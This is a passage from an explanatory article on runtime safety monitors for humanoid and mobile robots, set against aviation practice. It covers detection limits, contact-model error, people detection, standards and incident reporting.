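The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes hazards from loads such as molten metal and acids. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 will cover its integration into a particular job. Agility is helping to write the standard and a related US technical report. That brings useful experience to the committee, but it gives the company a say in the rules for its own product.

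A published standard would specify what evidence manufacturers should collect, but it wouldn't provide the missing failure rate for a balancing controller. Someone would still have to measure that rate or avoid relying on it.

### Speed and position do not capture every danger

Much of flight safety depends on a few quantities. An aircraft avoids many of the worst accidents by staying above the terrain, clear of other traffic and within its load limits. But a robot can injure someone while keeping every joint within its limits, for example by pouring boiling water over their hand.

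Suppose the monitor measures the robot's position, speed and grip force, which together form the state *x*. Pouring cold water and pouring boiling water can produce the same *x*, and therefore the same safety margin *h*(*x*), so no trigger threshold can allow one and stop the other. The designer has to forbid both or measure something that distinguishes them.

In this example, a thermometer is enough. In general, the best reply is to add a sensor that measures the danger, because the designer can then set a bound in the usual way. This works well in a factory, where engineers know beforehand what the robot will handle. A general-purpose robot in a home could meet too many dangerous combinations for anyone to list, and many of them depend on what an object is or what a person is about to do. Zheng and colleagues make the similar point that safety requirements concern objects and their relationships,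 whereas a camera supplies pixels.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that checks the task as well as the vehicle. A simulated car had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within its fuel budget. They inserted faulty commands, such as one that skipped a checkpoint, and ran each type of monitor 108 times.

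| Monitor | Detection rate for impossible missions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Vehicle safety only, with a Simplex backup | 0% | 44% |
| Present state of the mission | 41% | 44% |
| Predicted state of the vehicle and mission | 59% | 73% |

A monitor that checked the mission's current state detected many faults but didn't raise the success rate, because it often acted after the mission had gone badly wrong. A task-level monitor therefore needs to trigger early, for the same reason a geofence monitor does.

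The vehicle-safety monitor's score of zero is unsurprising because it had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The study shows that task rules need a separate monitor, but the rules it covered are easy to monitor. Checkpoints, boundaries and fuel are already numbers, and the simulator supplied them. Even so, the best monitor missed 41% of the impossible missions. Extending this approach to a rule such as "don't pour boiling water on people" would require reliable information about what is in the kettle and where everyone's hands are.

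This gap matters more when the robot's work is more varied. Measuring speed, force and position misses few of the dangers posed by a robot that only moves sealed boxes, but it may miss most of those posed by a kitchen robot.

### Contact makes recovery harder to predict

An aircraft in flight touches only air, so the forces on it usually change smoothly. The simple model in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* was good enough for an F-16. But the forces on a robot change abruptly when a foot lands or a hand touches something. They also depend on details that may be unknown, such as how slippery the floor is or how a bag's contents will shift.

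Meng and colleagues identified six main causes of falls in experiments with real hardware: sensor noise, outside forces, slipping, tripping, delays, and differences between the robot and its model. Several can occur together, such as a slip during a delay, which makes it hard to choose a worst case for setting the trigger threshold.

The stopping study by Sun and colleagues shows how much one unknown can matter. They trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current state, which is a learned version of checking whether the state is in the recoverable set. Changing the simulator's joint damping and motor control after training had little effect on the predictions, but more friction than in training made them much worse.

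| | Usual friction | Higher friction |
|---|---|---|
| States from which the stop failed | 30.5% | 36.8% |
| Share of those states that the monitor missed | 11.2% | 25.3% |
| Unsafe states missed, as a share of all states | 3.4% | 9.3% |

Better grip makes a sudden stop more dangerous for a legged robot. Normally the feet slip slightly, which absorbs some of the robot's motion. On a high-friction floor they stick, and the robot tips over the edge of its feet. An engineer who tested only slippery floors, assuming they were the worst case, would miss this failure.

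On recordings from the physical robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. That test used only five runs of one task, and the monitor's output was still scored against simulated stops. If the simulator models contact badly, the monitor could match the simulated results and still be wrong about the real robot.

In simulation, the strictest cutoff caught 99.4% of unsafe states but wrongly rejected 38% of safe ones. The most permissive cutoff caught 81.5% and wrongly rejected about 1%. A robot using the strictest cutoff would constantly interrupt its work, and if it does this with a stop that can cause a fall, false alarms are a safety risk.

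Sun and colleagues argue that catching over 99% of unsafe states satisfies safety integrity level 2, a grade of reliability roughly comparable to PL d. This claim is too strong because the grade also requires evidence about hardware faults and how the developer built the software, which a percentage measured on one simulated task can't replace. Three of them later co-wrote the Siemens study, where they say more cautiously that a learned monitor of this kind does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

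Model error also affects robots without legs. The wheeled delivery robot kept crossing its bound until its designers made the monitor act sooner. Acting sooner can also work for an arm that handles known parts, especially if the arm weighs each part before moving it quickly. With unknown objects, nobody can say how large the safety buffer should be, and a buffer large enough for every possible object may leave the robot unable to do anything useful.

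Error in the physical model is one of the most serious gaps, because replacing a bad network with a good one does not repair a safety proof that rests on a poor model of the physics.

### The monitor has to find people

Most aircraft monitors don't have to recognise anything. A geofence monitor needs a position and a map, and many aircraft broadcast where they are. A light curtain doesn't have to recognise anything either, because it reacts to whatever interrupts its beams. The one in the Siemens cell reacts in 11 milliseconds.

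A mobile robot can't take a fixed light curtain with it. It can carry a laser scanner and stop for any object nearby, but a robot that has to pick up boxes can't stop for every box. It has to distinguish people from things, usually with a neural network. The safety monitor then relies on the same kind of unassured function it is supposed to supervise.

The new Digit takes this approach, using AI and new sensors to detect people. Agility Robotics says the detection runs on an NVIDIA computing platform that is part of the robot's safety concept. The company also wants standards to require measured performance for such networks and continued checks after deployment, in case conditions change. Those requirements are sensible, but Agility's account gives no figure for how often the system misses someone.

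Showing that the miss rate is low enough would take a very large number of tests. Suppose people approach a robot ten times an hour, and the maker wants fewer than one missed person per million hours. The network may then miss at most one approach in 10 million, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent approaches without a miss. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. The earlier models worked behind barriers, but even if people had approached the robots ten times an hour throughout, that would amount to 650,000 approaches, about 2% of the number needed.

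According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), reflections and dust can disrupt a robot's perception in factories. In crowded rooms, furniture may hide all but a person's arm or foot. A network that estimates its own uncertainty, as Zheng and colleagues propose, helps with blurred images, but not when it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

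The Siemens team dealt with the problem by keeping its safety argument narrow. Its G1 has a lidar (laser sensor) that stops the robot near obstacles, but the team had not established that this function was reliable or independent of other parts, so the safety argument relies on the light curtain instead.

A designer who cannot use a light curtain can still limit what depends on the network. A conventional scanner can enforce a low speed whenever anything is nearby, and the robot can limit its force so that touching an undetected person does no harm. This works well for a light arm but much less well for a heavy humanoid, which can injure someone by falling even if it was moving slowly.

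### The institutions around the aircraft

Aviation safety depends on people and regulation as well as the aircraft. Pilots hold licences, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and qualified engineers maintain the fleet on a fixed schedule. Airlines must report serious incidents even when they cause no injuries, and authorities can order every operator to fix a fault. Nobody was hurt when a Lufthansa aircraft went into a dive in 2014, but EASA made an emergency procedure mandatory within five weeks.

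Robots get some of this support in factories, less in warehouses and very little in homes.

| | Factory | Warehouse | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Trained workers | Workers, temporary staff and visiting drivers | Anyone, including children and guests |
| Surroundings | Fixed layout and known parts | Shared aisles and changing loads | Unfamiliar rooms and objects |
| Maintenance | Technicians | Technicians | Mostly up to the owner |
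| Who notices a near miss | A supervisor or safety officer | A supervisor, if someone reports it | Perhaps only the owner |
| Who can stop every robot on site | The employer | The employer | The owner, who may not know there is a fault |

The standards reflect this difference. ISO 10218-1 does not cover robots that the public, people of all ages or non-working adults can access (ISO, 2025). A manufacturer who moves a factory arm into a home kitchen therefore can't rely on that standard, even if the arm and its software haven't changed. For industrial mobile robots, a part of the US standard R15.08 published in 2026 sets out the user's responsibilities for safe operation, according to ANSI. These responsibilities resemble an airline's duties but are more limited, and households have no safety organisation comparable to an airline's.

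Incident reporting may be the easiest institution to copy. Workplace rules often require employers to report deaths and serious injuries, but a robot that stops a few centimetres from someone's head may leave no record outside the company. An RTA system already detects such events, so manufacturers could record every intervention and the state in which it began, and share the serious ones with a regulator. Reports from homes would have to leave out private camera images, and could include only speeds, distances and the reason for the stop.

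Reports are especially valuable while fleets are small. The data fault behind the Qantas dive had affected an aircraft's path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, over 400 times Agility's total operating hours. Even 65,000 hours without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours. Pooling data from several manufacturers would help if their robots and tasks are similar enough to compare.

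Fixing a whole fleet could be easier for robots than for aircraft, because many robots can receive new software over a network. But a bad update can also reach a whole fleet, as the A320 recall showed.

Manufacturers or regulators also need to know which robots have a fault. China's draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028 includes a unique identifier for each robot, according to Xinhua. Combined with records of software and parts, the identifiers could help trace every affected robot, much as serial numbers do for aircraft. The draft was open for comment until 23 September 2026.

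Researchers have studied the machines more than these institutions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social questions. It also found that research has been slow to take up important safety standards.

Agility plans to gain experience in factories and warehouses before moving to shops, hospitals and eventually homes. This order is sensible because employers can train staff, restrict access and withdraw a faulty robot. It also lets the company improve its stopping and detection systems where mistakes are less likely to hurt someone. But the evidence will come from robots working around trained adults in familiar layouts, so the company would still have to test how the robot behaves when a child grabs its leg or a guest walks up behind it.
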